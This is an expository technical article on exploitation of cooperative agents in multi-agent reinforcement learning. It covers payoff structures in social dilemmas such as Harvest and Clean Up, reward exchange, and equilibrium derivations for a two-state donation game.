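# Why cooperative agents get exploited in multi-agent reinforcement learning: the reward, the environment, or both

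## What exploitation means, and what counts as reward or environment

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared world. Each agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to receive more. Engineers use this method to train teams of robots and agents that play video games. Researchers also use it to model how groups share a fishery or maintain an irrigation system. In those models, an agent that gives up reward to help others often ends up worse off than the agents that let it do so. The cause may be the reward, the rules of the simulated world, both, or the way the agents learn. Identifying the cause requires defining "reward", "environment" and "exploitation", because each has more than one meaning in this literature.

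### From one learner to a Markov game

With a single agent, the world is in some state at each time step. The agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent gets a reward. This process is called Markov because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that takes in what the agent sees and outputs a probability for each action. Learning means changing the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards. Later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 as much as the same reward now.

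A Markov game puts several such agents into one world. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, list its parts. There are n agents and a set of states, a state being everything the simulator keeps track of (where each agent stands, which apples are ripe, how dirty the river is). Each agent has its own set of actions, such as stepping forward or turning. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state once all n agents have acted, so no single agent controls where the world goes. An observation function settles how much of the state each agent sees, often only a small window of the grid around it. And a payoff function for each agent turns the state and everyone's actions into a number. Agent i's long-run return is

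$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_{i,t}\right]$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is its payoff at step t and the expectation runs over the policies of all the agents as well as over chance. An agent can therefore lose return without changing anything it does, because somebody else has learned something.

In a social dilemma, each agent has its own payoff, and these payoffs partly conflict. Social dilemmas therefore fall between games where every agent receives the same payoff, so none can gain at the group's expense, and two-agent games where the payoffs always sum to zero, so the agents cannot gain together.

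### Greed, fear and the four payoffs

In the smallest social dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses the customary letters for the payoffs. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (for "temptation") and the cooperator gets S (for "sucker"). The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and at least one of two motives to defect, greed or fear, is present. The third inequality means that two players do better by both cooperating than by taking turns defecting on each other. Greed is T > R, meaning that a player gets more by defecting on a cooperator than by cooperating with it. Fear is P > S, meaning that a player facing a defector gets more by defecting than by cooperating.

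Their three textbook games show the motives together and apart.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by one point either way, but two players who both defect get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

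### Exploitation of a cooperator

A defector exploits a cooperator when the cooperator gets less than it would from mutual cooperation and the defector gets more than that amount. With two players, this means S < R < T, where S is the cooperator's payoff, R is each player's payoff from mutual cooperation, and T is the defector's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, these are 0, 3 and 4.

Exploitation in the strict sense requires the defector to gain as well as the cooperator to lose, so it needs greed, meaning that a player earns more by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating. Leibo and colleagues speak more broadly of a player "being exploited by a defector" whenever R > S, which includes the Stag Hunt. There the cooperator drops from 4 to 0, but the defector gets 3, one point less than it would have had by cooperating. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022),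 a catalogue of more than 50 multi-agent games, describes a boat race with roughly the same payoff structure. Two players share a boat, and each can either paddle, which is efficient if both do it, or flail. A paddler whose partner flails receives a penalty of 0.5, but a player who flails beside a steady paddler also does worse, on average, than if it had paddled.

Coins, from the same catalogue, does let one player exploit another. Two players collect coins in two colours, one colour belonging to each. Collecting any coin earns a reward of 1, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2. A cooperator takes only coins of its own colour, while a defector takes both colours. Suppose one coin of each colour appears, and a defector has a 50% chance of reaching the other player's coin first. Two cooperators get 1 each. A defector facing a cooperator gets 1.5 on average, and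 the cooperator gets −0.5. Two defectors average 0 each. So T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

Whether exploitation lasts depends partly on the game's payoffs. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) note in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* that the equilibria in Chicken are exactly the outcomes where one player cooperates and the other defects. An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no single agent gains by changing its own. The exploited player in Chicken gets 1 and would get 0 if it defected too, so it keeps cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting would raise its payoff from 0 to 1, and the only equilibrium is mutual defection. A cooperator that learns well from its own payoff should therefore stop cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Lasting exploitation there needs another explanation: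 a fixed policy, slow learning, or a learner that maximises something other than its own payoff.

Each agent's payoff should be compared with what that same agent would get under mutual cooperation. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives a prisoner's dilemma in which payoffs are years in prison and one player has a previous conviction that adds five years to every outcome. The player without the conviction gets −1 under mutual cooperation and −3 if it cooperates while the other defects. The player with the conviction gets −6 under mutual cooperation and −5 if it defects while the other cooperates. The exploiter's −5 is lower than the victim's −3, but compared with mutual cooperation, the victim serves two more years and the exploiter serves one fewer.

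Three other things go by similar names. Mutual defection leaves both players with the poor payoff P, but neither does better than under mutual cooperation, so neither has exploited the other. Over-harvesting is the ruin of a shared stock. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), learning agents got so good at picking apples that the field was bare about 500 steps into each episode. At their low point, they gathered less than half of what they had gathered at the start of training, when they moved at random. A lone agent in a similar world learned to harvest sustainably. Heavy pickers can exploit restrained ones on the way to such a collapse, but showing that they did requires comparing how much each agent gathered. The third is the technical use of "exploitation" in reinforcement learning, which means taking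 the action that currently looks best, rather than exploring other actions to see what they do, and doesn't imply that another agent is harmed.

### Cooperation as a policy: Harvest and Clean Up

In a grid world, a single move can't be labelled cooperative or defecting, because the same step to the left may take an agent towards the last apple in a patch or out of somebody's way. Leibo and colleagues therefore label whole policies. They choose a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent fires a beam that knocks its rival out of the game, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between get no label. They then run full episodes with pairs of labelled policies and use the average returns as R, S, T and P. If the inequalities hold for these averages, the Markov game together with the two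 sets of policies is a sequential social dilemma. Because the policies are part of the definition, whether a grid world is a dilemma can depend on how they are labelled.

Harvest is one of two games that have become the standard cases. Agents collect apples worth 1 each, and apples regrow only near other apples. In the five-agent version used by Hughes and colleagues, an empty spot refills with probability 0.05 per step if there are three or more apples within two squares, 0.02 if there are two, and 0.005 if there is one. The average waits are therefore 20, 50 and 200 steps. With no apples nearby, the spot never refills. An agent that picks one of three neighbouring apples gets the full reward for it, but regrowth slows for everyone. A cooperator in Harvest is an agent that holds back from picking where apples are scarce.

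In Clean Up, agents must work to keep apples growing, rather than hold back from harvesting as in Harvest. Apples grow in an orchard, at a rate that falls as waste builds up in a river some distance away. At each step, new waste appears with probability 0.5 until it covers 40% of the river, at which point no apples grow. Episodes begin with the river past that point, so an agent must clean it before any agent can eat. Cleaning earns no reward and takes the cleaner away from the orchard. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) explains that the clean river is a public good, so each individual has a motive to harvest instead of clean.

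Clean Up and Harvest each exist in several versions. Hughes and colleagues used five agents, the later Melting Pot version of Clean Up has seven, and the regrowth rule in Harvest differs between versions.

Clean Up also shows why the benchmark of mutual cooperation needs to be stated. If all seven agents cleaned all the time, nobody would eat, so "always clean" cannot be the cooperative policy. Agapiou and colleagues note that apples grow fastest when two agents clean at once, and they include a test in which four agents already clean constantly, so newcomers help the group most by eating. A sensible benchmark is for the agents to take turns. By that benchmark, a fixed split into two cleaners and five eaters can count as exploitation even when it produces plenty of apples and every agent was trained to want that arrangement. This is because the definition depends on how payoffs are distributed,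 not on the agents' motives.

### Reading a Schelling diagram

A game with more than two players does not fit in a two-by-two table, so researchers draw a Schelling diagram instead. The horizontal axis shows how many *other* agents cooperate. One curve shows the return to an agent that also cooperates, and the other shows the return to an agent that defects.

In a simple public goods game, five players each have a dollar that they may put into a common fund. The game doubles the fund and splits it equally among all five, so each dollar given returns 40 cents to every player, including the giver. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly richer public goods game.

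| Others who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to a cooperator | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Return to a defector | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The two numbers in each column are the payoffs a single agent chooses between. The defector's advantage at the left end, 1.0 to 0.4, is called fear, and its advantage at the right end, 2.6 to 2.0, is called greed. Both curves rise to the right because every agent does better when more of the others contribute. With two players, the diagram has just two columns, P over S on the left and T over R on the right.

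In a mixed group, a cooperator has one fewer cooperating companion than a defector, so their payoffs have to be read from different columns. With three cooperators and two defectors, each cooperator has two cooperating companions and gets 1.2, while each defector has three and gets 2.2. This is exploitation because the defectors get more than the 2.0 they would get under full cooperation. With two cooperators and three defectors, the payoffs fall to 0.8 and 1.8. The defectors still get a dollar more than the cooperators, but they now get less than 2.0. This outcome is unequal and wasteful, but it isn't exploitation by the definition, because the defectors would do better if all five contributed.

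Nobody can work out the curves for Harvest and Clean Up by hand, so Hughes and colleagues estimated them by training agents with restricted options. In Harvest, they forced some agents to show restraint by barring them from picking apples in sparse areas. In Clean Up, they turned some agents into free-riders by removing their ability to clean, and gave the others a small group reward so that they would keep cleaning. Both sets of curves had the shape of a dilemma. They call this proof, but it covers only the policies that this training produced.

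### Payoff and training reward

In the games so far, each agent receives a payoff, the number the game assigns it for what happened. This can differ from the training reward, which is the signal that the learning algorithm maximises. The two are the same unless a designer separates them, as designers of cooperative agents often do. Hughes and colleagues distinguish "extrinsic" reward from "subjective" reward, which they calculate by subtracting a penalty for unequal takings from the extrinsic reward. Agapiou and colleagues call any signal added to the environment's own reward a pseudoreward. Their cooking game has an optional pseudoreward, which they warn users to turn off before testing.

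Training reward and payoff can differ widely. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), four agents share an apple field and can zap one another. The handcrafted training reward gives an agent 1 for the first apple it collects before anyone zaps it. The first zap it receives subtracts 1 and cancels the apple's reward. If nobody fires, an agent that eats one apple and an agent that eats forty both get a training reward of 1, although the second agent's payoff is forty times as large.

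The simplest way to give agents a stake in each other is reward exchange, which Willis and colleagues write as

$$V'_i = sV_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} V_j$$

Each of the n agents keeps a share s of its own return and receives a share (1 − s)/(n − 1) of every other agent's return. At s = 1, the agent is purely selfish. At s = 1/n, both shares equal 1/n, so every agent maximises the average return, which is the team reward. Willis and colleagues look for the largest s at which agents still prefer to cooperate, and call it the self-interest level.

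In the five-player example above, the three contributors each have a payoff of 1.2 and the two defectors each have 2.2. At s = 1/5, the formula gives all five a training reward of 1.6. Training rewards are always equal when s = 1/n, so they can't be used to detect exploitation, and it has to be measured in payoffs.

Willis and colleagues present the exchange as a contract under which agents hand over part of their future rewards. If the rewards are actually transferred, then at s = 0.5 the contributors would end up with 1.45 and the defectors with about 1.83, below the 2.0 of full cooperation, and the exploitation would be gone even though nobody had changed behaviour. If the contract is only a training method, the payoffs stay at 1.2 and 2.2 and only the learner's target changes. The formula and what the agents learn are the same on both readings, but the cooperators are exploited only on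 the second. From here on, "payoff" means the amount before any such exchange.

### A freeze and a fine

The boundary between reward and environment is less firm than the one between payoff and training reward. Most versions of Harvest and Clean Up let agents punish each other with a beam, but its effect varies between papers. In the version by Perolat and colleagues, an agent hit by the beam leaves the game for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses payoff directly, though the target misses the apples it would have picked. They thought removal was more realistic than the fines used in earlier experiments with human players, because it acts inside the game and not only on the scores. Hughes and colleagues returned to fines, with 1 for the agent that fires and 50 for the agent it hits. In the version of Clean Up by Agapiou and colleagues, the beam removes the target for 50 steps. Another of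 their games combines removal with a fine. A first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second within 50 steps removes it for another 25 and fines it 10.

On paper a freeze is a change to the environment dynamics and a fine is a change to the payoff. To an agent deciding whether to defect they can be the same thing. Suppose a free-rider collects g apples per step. Freezing it for k steps costs it, in discounted return,

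$$F = g\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

With g = 0.5, γ = 0.99 and k = 25, F is about 11.1. To deter this agent, a designer can write a rule that freezes it for 25 steps or one that fines it 11.1, and if the freeze makes defection unprofitable, so does the fine. With the same g and γ, the fine of 50 in Hughes and colleagues' games would be equivalent to removing the agent permanently.

The same rule can belong to the payoff function or the transition function, depending on how the simulator is written. If the simulator rewards an agent as it picks each apple, confiscating eleven apples means giving a negative reward, so the rule is part of the payoff function. If the simulator instead puts apples in a basket and rewards the agent for the contents when the episode ends, confiscation removes eleven apples from the basket. The basket is part of the state, so the rule is part of the transition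 function. Ignoring discounting, the agents face the same incentives in both cases.

The freeze and the fine are equivalent only for an agent that earns 0.5 per step. On a bare field, a freeze takes away no reward, while a fine takes away as much as ever. Even when they deter equally, they affect the rest of the group differently. Perolat and colleagues found that time-outs reduced the number of agents harvesting, which let the apples recover. A fined agent can keep picking, and in Hughes and colleagues' Harvest runs, fines consumed much of what the group had gathered.

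The term "environment" is also ambiguous because, as Du and colleagues point out, each learner's environment includes the other agents. Changing the training reward of four agents in a group of five therefore changes the fifth agent's environment, even though the simulator's rules stay the same. Agapiou and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by separating the "substrate", meaning the map and its physics, from the population of agents on it. In that usage, environment dynamics covers how states change, what agents can observe, how many agents there are and who meets whom, but not the goals the other agents have learned.

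We can therefore say whether the reward or the environment caused an exploitation only after specifying a change and a starting point. In the public goods game, a fund multiplies contributions by k and splits the result equally among all n players. A player who gives a dollar loses it and gets k/n back, as does everyone else, so its training reward changes by s(k/n − 1) + (1 − s)k/n, which simplifies to k/n − s. With selfish players (s = 1), n = 5 and k = 2, giving lowers a player's training reward by 0.6, and defectors gain at the expense of anyone who contributes. If s falls to 0.2, giving raises the reward by 0.2. Giving has the same effect if s stays at 1 and k rises to 6, which corresponds to tripling the number of apples each spell of cleaning produces in Clean Up. Either change is enough, so from that starting point the reward and the environment can equally well be called the cause.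 But if s starts at 0.2, raising k from 2 to 6 changes nobody's choice, because everyone was already contributing.

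## Equilibrium analysis of a game whose state depends on cooperation

In a public goods game with fixed rules, a contribution pays out at once and the next round starts afresh. In Harvest and Clean Up, by contrast, agents' current actions determine how many apples there will be later. The smallest game with this property has two players, two actions and two states, and a few lines of algebra give its equilibria.

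The analysis starts from the donation game. A player who cooperates incurs a cost c and gives the other player a benefit b, where b > c > 0. A player who defects does neither. If the players meet only once, the payoffs are R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma with greed and fear both equal to c. With b = 2 and c = 1, two cooperators get 1 each, while a defector facing a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

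### A productive state and a degraded one

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the benefit of cooperation depend on the state of the world. A cooperator gives the other player b_A in the productive state A, but only b_B in the degraded state B. The cost of cooperating is c in both states. The next round takes place in A if both players cooperate and in B if either defects, whatever the current state. Each agent sees only which state it is in, so it can't tell who defected or how often. A policy is therefore a pair of actions, one for each state, such as "cooperate in A, defect in B", and there are four possible policies.

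As long as b_B exceeds c, each round on its own is still a prisoner's dilemma, but defecting also hurts the agent in the next round. The incentive gap combines both effects: it is the expected discounted return from cooperating minus the return from defecting, given how the other agent behaves. Geng and colleagues prove that the sign of this gap determines whether a policy can last. If the action that the policy prescribes has the strictly higher return in every state, learners near that policy go back to it after a small disturbance. If the other action has the higher return in any state, the policy is not an equilibrium of learning.

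Their proof covers two common kinds of learner. A Q-learning agent estimates the return from each action in each state and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. An actor–critic agent directly adjusts the probabilities of its actions based on estimated returns. The conditions below hold for agents that rarely explore.

### Deriving the two conditions

Suppose both agents always cooperate. Bellman's equation sets the value of a state equal to the payoff now plus γ times the value of the next state:

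$$V_A = b_A - c + \gamma V_A, \qquad V_B = b_B - c + \gamma V_A$$

Both lines end in γV_A because mutual cooperation leads to A from either state. Subtracting one from the other gives V_A − V_B = b_A − b_B. Being in B therefore reduces benefits for only one round, since mutual cooperation returns the game to A.

An agent that defects once in A gets b_A instead of b_A − c, and then finds itself in B. Its incentive gap is

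$$\Delta = (b_A - c + \gamma V_A) - (b_A + \gamma V_B) = \gamma(b_A - b_B) - c$$

The same calculation in B gives the same number. Always cooperating is therefore stable if γ exceeds c/(b_A − b_B), which is possible only if degradation reduces b by more than c.

"Cooperate in A, defect in B" works differently. Once the agents are in B, both defect for ever and get nothing, so V_B = 0, while V_A = (b_A − c)/(1 − γ). An agent that defects in A takes b_A and gets 0 from then on. The gap in A is

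$$\Delta_A = \frac{b_A - c}{1-\gamma} - b_A = \frac{\gamma b_A - c}{1-\gamma}$$

which is positive if γ exceeds c/b_A. In B, an agent that cooperates alone pays c and doesn't get out, so defecting there is the better choice, as the policy requires.

The benefit b_B doesn't appear in this second condition. Under "cooperate in A, defect in B", state B mostly signals that somebody defected, and the agents respond by defecting. This is a heavier penalty than one poor round, so it also deters less patient agents. With b_A = 5, b_B = 2 and c = 1, the values in Geng and colleagues' simulations, the punishing policy needs γ above 0.2 and always cooperating needs γ above about 0.33. Their Q-learners, with γ = 0.999, ended up always cooperating even though they started out defecting. The punishing policy is fragile when agents explore, because one exploratory defection in A makes both agents defect.

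Of the other two policies, "defect in A, cooperate in B" is never stable. Always defecting is stable for any values of the benefits, because when the other agent defects, the next state is B whatever the first agent does, so cooperating only lowers its payoff by c.

### Exploiting an agent that never retaliates

If one agent always cooperates, the benefit a selfish learner receives each round depends only on the learner's own previous action. Each time the learner cooperates, it loses c now and gains an extra b_A − b_B in the next round, with no effect after that. These effects don't depend on the learner's other choices, so if one act of cooperation increases the learner's total payoff, every act does.

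Starting in A, a permanent defector gets b_A once and b_B in every later round. Compared with mutual cooperation, it gains

$$b_A + \frac{\gamma b_B}{1-\gamma} - \frac{b_A - c}{1-\gamma} = \frac{c - \gamma(b_A - b_B)}{1-\gamma}$$

An agent gains by exploiting the cooperator exactly when γ(b_A − b_B) is less than c. When it is greater than c, the environment dynamics alone remove the incentive to exploit an agent that never retaliates, even if neither agent's training reward includes the other's payoff.

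The changing state protects cooperators by removing the motive to defect. With benefits of 5 and 2, a permanent defector gets 2 per round after the first, compared with 4 from mutual cooperation, so a patient learner has reason to stop. Until it stops, the cooperator gets −1 per round. This isn't exploitation by the definition used here, because the defector also gets less than it would from mutual cooperation, but the cooperator loses as much as if it were. The loss would continue if the defector had a fixed policy or its γ were too low.

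Repetition without a changing state gives no such protection. In the ordinary repeated donation game, the benefit is always b, and Geng and colleagues let each agent see what both did in the previous round. If both agents always cooperate, the incentive gap is −c after every possible history. An unconditional cooperator gives the benefit whatever its partner does, and defection doesn't lead to a worse state, so the partner loses nothing by defecting. Likewise, setting b_A = b_B in the two-state game makes the condition for always cooperating impossible to meet.

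| Game | Policy of both agents | Response to a defection | Stable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated, fixed b | Always cooperate | None | Never |
| Repeated, fixed b | Tit-for-tat | Copy it | Never |
| Repeated, fixed b | Grim trigger | Defect for ever | γ > c/b |
| Repeated, fixed b | Win-stay, lose-shift | Defect for one round | γ > c/(b − c) |
| Two states | Cooperate in A, defect in B | Defect while in B | γ > c/b_A |
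| Two states | Always cooperate | None | γ > c/(b_A − b_B) |

Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, also fails. Against a tit-for-tat partner, an agent with γ above c/b does best to cooperate unconditionally, even right after the partner has defected, so it stops copying defections. If γ is below c/b, it does best to defect every time. Win-stay, lose-shift avoids this problem. It cooperates after rounds in which both players made the same move and defects after all others, so two such agents punish a defection for one round and then resume cooperating.

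Grim trigger and "cooperate in A, defect in B" have the same threshold, and Geng and colleagues report an exact correspondence between them. Always cooperating depends on a real difference in what the two states produce and has no counterpart in the repeated game.

### Two changes, neither sufficient alone

Geng and colleagues keep their agents selfish throughout. Adding reward exchange to their game shows how a change to the reward and a change to the environment combine. As before, s is the share of its own payoff that each agent keeps. Let b_A = 2, b_B = 1.1, c = 1 and γ = 0.45. In the starting case, s = 1 and the world stays in A whatever the agents do. The reward change lowers s to 0.7. The environment change lets defection lead to B.

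When the state is fixed at A and the agents are selfish, an agent's payoff from cooperating is 1 less than from defecting, a gap of −1. If s falls to 0.7, the agent's own loss of 1 counts for 0.7 and the other agent's gain of 2 counts for 0.6, so the gap is −0.1. If the agents stay selfish but the state can change, defecting loses 0.9 one round later, worth 0.405 now, so the gap is −0.595. With both changes, the gap is −0.1 + 0.405 = +0.305. In B, the other agent gains less from cooperation, so the gap with both changes is −0.7 + 0.33 + 0.405 = +0.035.

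| Incentive gap when both always cooperate | World fixed in A | State depends on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | −1 | −0.595 |
| s = 0.7 | −0.1 | +0.305 in A, +0.035 in B |

Always cooperating is stable only in the bottom right cell. In the cell above it, "Cooperate in A, defect in B" is not stable either, despite its lower threshold, because its gap there is (0.9 − 1)/0.55, or −0.182. A better memory would not help, because the worst a partner can do to a defector is leave it with nothing afterwards, and that deters a selfish agent only if γb_A is at least c. Here γb_A is 0.9 and c is 1, so no policy keeps two selfish agents cooperating in every round.

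A defector can gain the same payoff in both cells on the right. Against an unconditional cooperator, a permanent defector starting in A earns a discounted payoff of 2.9, compared with 1.82 from mutual cooperation, and the cooperator gets −1.82. At s = 0.7, the trained partner doesn't exploit the cooperator because its training reward includes the cooperator's loss. A newcomer trained only on its own payoff would. But when γ(b_A − b_B) exceeds c, the newcomer gains nothing by defecting.

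The two changes also do not guarantee cooperation. If the partner defects, the next state is B whatever the agent does, so the transitions contribute nothing to the gap. The gap is −0.1 in A and −0.37 in B, and always defecting remains stable. A pair that starts out defecting can therefore keep defecting, even in the one cell where cooperation would last.

### Why additive incentives look like an interaction

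The two changes have additive effects on the incentive gap. The reward change raises it by 0.9 and the environment change by 0.405, so together they raise it by 1.305, from −1 to +0.305. The effects add because two agents that both cooperate receive equal payoffs, and exchanging shares of equal payoffs does not change the value of each state.

A learner, however, responds to the sign of the gap. Suppose an experimenter starts the agents close to cooperation and records only whether cooperation lasts. It lasts in only one of the four cells, where the reward is changed and the environment is responsive. The reward change therefore works only in a responsive environment, which statisticians call an interaction, even though the underlying incentives contain no interaction.

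The conclusions depend on the value of s. At s = 0.6, the reward change is enough by itself, so cooperation lasts in both cells with that change and the environment seems irrelevant. At s = 0.95, cooperation fails in all four cells, and neither change seems to have any effect. The pattern in the table requires s to lie between two thresholds. With the world fixed in A, cooperation becomes stable below s = 0.667. With a changing state, always cooperating becomes stable below about 0.717. State B sets this second limit because the benefit to the other agent is smaller there. The range between the thresholds is narrow, although "cooperate in A, defect in B" remains stable up to about 0.94.

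Neither the reward change nor the environment change is enough on its own to sustain cooperation when agents see only the state, but the reward change is enough if they also remember the previous round. With the world fixed in A and s = 0.7, a lone defector gets a training reward of 1.1, and if its partner plays grim trigger, it gets 0 from then on. Continued cooperation is worth 1.82, so grim trigger is stable.

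Sudden changes of this kind also occur in simulated learners. Barfuss (2024), in *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, documents simulations with several stable outcomes, abrupt transitions and hysteresis, meaning that the outcome depends on the direction from which a parameter reached its current value. We should expect hysteresis in the two-state game because always defecting is stable on both sides of the threshold. Lowering γ below the threshold destroys unconditional cooperation, but raising it again doesn't by itself bring cooperation back.

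### Larger groups

Geng and colleagues use a public goods game with k players, in which the fund multiplies each contribution of c by r_A in state A and by r_B in state B. They assume k > r_A > r_B > 1, which makes every round a dilemma. The state changes from A to B with probability equal to the fraction of players who defect, and it returns to A only if everyone cooperates.

If everybody cooperates, the difference in value between the states is c(r_A − r_B). A player who defects in A saves c(1 − r_A/k), but it raises the chance of degradation only from 0 to 1/k. Its incentive gap is therefore

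$$\Delta_A = \frac{c}{k}\left[r_A - k + \gamma(r_A - r_B)\right]$$

so full cooperation requires k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B). This is the whole condition if γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. If it is smaller, a player in B may prefer to let the others attempt the recovery, and k must also stay below r_B/[1 − γ(r_A − r_B)].

The simulations used r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, which puts the bound on group size at about 4.4. Groups of two don't face a dilemma with these values, so the feedback makes full cooperation stable only in groups of three and four. In the simulations, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew.

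The limit on group size comes from the degradation rule. If a single defector always degraded the world, the 1/k would disappear from the penalty, and with the same numbers the gap would be positive in groups of any size. Policies that punish are also stable in much larger groups. At γ = 0.9, "cooperate in A, defect in B" is stable in groups of up to 18 players, compared with four for always cooperating.

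The probability of recovery has a similar effect. Geng and colleagues also solve the game for the case where a fully cooperating group in B returns to A only with some probability. Slower recovery makes degradation last longer, which deters defection in A, but it also makes trying to escape B less worthwhile. Under their formulas, at γ = 0.9 and with the same values of r, groups of up to four can fully cooperate if recovery is certain, up to seven if its probability is 0.2, and up to four again if it is 0.1.

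### Cooperation in stochastic games, and feedback that fails

The two-state donation game comes from work on evolution. In *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues (2018) studied populations of 100 players who copy one another and are more likely to copy those who earn more. (A stochastic game is another name for a Markov game.) The players see the current state and remember what happened in the previous round. Populations moved quickly towards full cooperation in the two-state game, at parameter values where neither state produced much cooperation when played repeatedly on its own.

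Win-stay, lose-shift explains most of this. Take two such players with no discounting, and let one of them defect once in the better game. It gets b₁ in that round. In the next round both defect in the worse game and get nothing. They then cooperate in the worse game for b₂ − c and return to the better one. Had nobody defected, the same three rounds would have paid 3(b₁ − c). Defecting doesn't pay if

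$$3(b_1 - c) \ge b_1 + (b_2 - c), \quad\text{that is,}\quad 2b_1 - b_2 \ge 2c$$

In a repeated game with a single state, the condition is b ≥ 2c. With b₁ = 1.8, b₂ = 1.3 and c = 1, neither state meets this condition on its own, but the combined game passes because 2b₁ − b₂ = 2.3, which exceeds 2c = 2. Hilbe and colleagues explain that a defector loses both from its partner's response and from the move to the game with lower payoffs.

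They then tried all eight deterministic rules in which the next state depends only on how many players have just cooperated. Players spent more of their time in the better game under six of the rules, but they cooperated only under the two in which mutual cooperation leads to the better game and mutual defection to the worse one, regardless of which game follows a round with one defector. With four players and five states, cooperation was highest when any defection led straight to the poorest state, and lowest when all five states were equally rich. Cooperation is helped by making players' prospects depend on their behaviour, especially when behaviour makes the most difference in the best state. Both results count against the idea that a generous environment encourages cooperation.

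Hilbe and colleagues also found that unconditional cooperation can be stable in a version of the game where defection leads to a time-out without profitable interactions. Geng and colleagues later obtained the same result for reinforcement learners, which matters because those agents learn from their own experience, whereas the process Hilbe and colleagues studied is driven by imitation.

Feedback from the environment does not help cooperators if players ignore the future. Hilbe and colleagues point out that in models where people play one-shot games and cooperators do worse in every environment, cooperators die out even though their behaviour improves the environment. In the two-state donation game, this is the case γ = 0, where the gap is −c. *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* describes an exception, in which each pair of players has its own environment. Selection can then favour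 cooperators even though they do worse in each environment taken singly. A defector degrades the game it plays with that partner, and the two of them bear the whole loss. If the whole population shares one environment, as all agents in Harvest do, defection still wins in one-shot play.

In *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, Chen, Zhang and Li (2026) get partial cooperation without any foresight, but they change the game more drastically. Payoffs depend on the current share of cooperators, and in a fully degraded world the payoffs of cooperators and defectors swap, so cooperating gives the higher immediate payoff. A population that would otherwise face a prisoner's dilemma settles at half cooperators and half defectors. The feedback removes the dilemma whenever cooperators are scarce, whereas the dilemma is always present in the two-state donation game.

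Whether a changing game favours cooperation also depends on the type of dilemma. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, placed players on networks where neighbours compete to fill vacant positions. Changing games favoured cooperation when the underlying game was the donation game, but not when it was a two-player public goods game, in which both players split the benefit, or the snowdrift game, a relative of Chicken in which cooperators split the cost. The donation game may be an unusually favourable case, so results from it may not hold for every social dilemma.

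### What the derivation assumes

Both conditions for the two-state game assume that agents know which state they are in. If they don't, the formula that Geng and colleagues use for learners with a single observation gives a gap of −c at every value of γ. The learner has one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting, and its next observation is the same after either action, so the estimated future value cancels out of the comparison. Such an agent will learn to exploit an unconditional cooperator even when doing so lowers its own long-run payoff. This failure comes from the learner's inability to observe the state, since the environment would still reward it for cooperating.

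Players who remember the last round cope better, though not always. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) compared populations that could see the state with populations that couldn't, using b₁ = 1.8, b₂ = 1.3 and c = 1. In one game, any defection in the better state moved players to the worse state for one round, after which they returned automatically. Populations that could see the state cooperated, while those that couldn't mostly defected. The second game was the same except that mutual defection kept players in the worse state. Both populations cooperated in this game, slightly more when they couldn't see the state. When players could see the state, small variants of win-stay, lose-shift could spread by chance, and defectors could invade some of them. Across the many games in the paper, information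 about the state usually helped cooperation.

The analysis also fixes how far ahead agents look and how quickly consequences arrive. If degradation arrived n rounds after a defection instead of one, the gap against an unconditional cooperator would be γⁿ(b_A − b_B) − c. With benefits of 5 and 2, a cost of 1 and γ = 0.99, cooperating would be better only for delays of up to 109 rounds. The analysis also assumes an infinite horizon. Two selfish agents that could count the rounds to a known end would both defect in the last one. The state in that round would then be worth nothing to either, so they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Agents that see only whether the state is A or B can't reason this way, but a neural network that can see a clock might.

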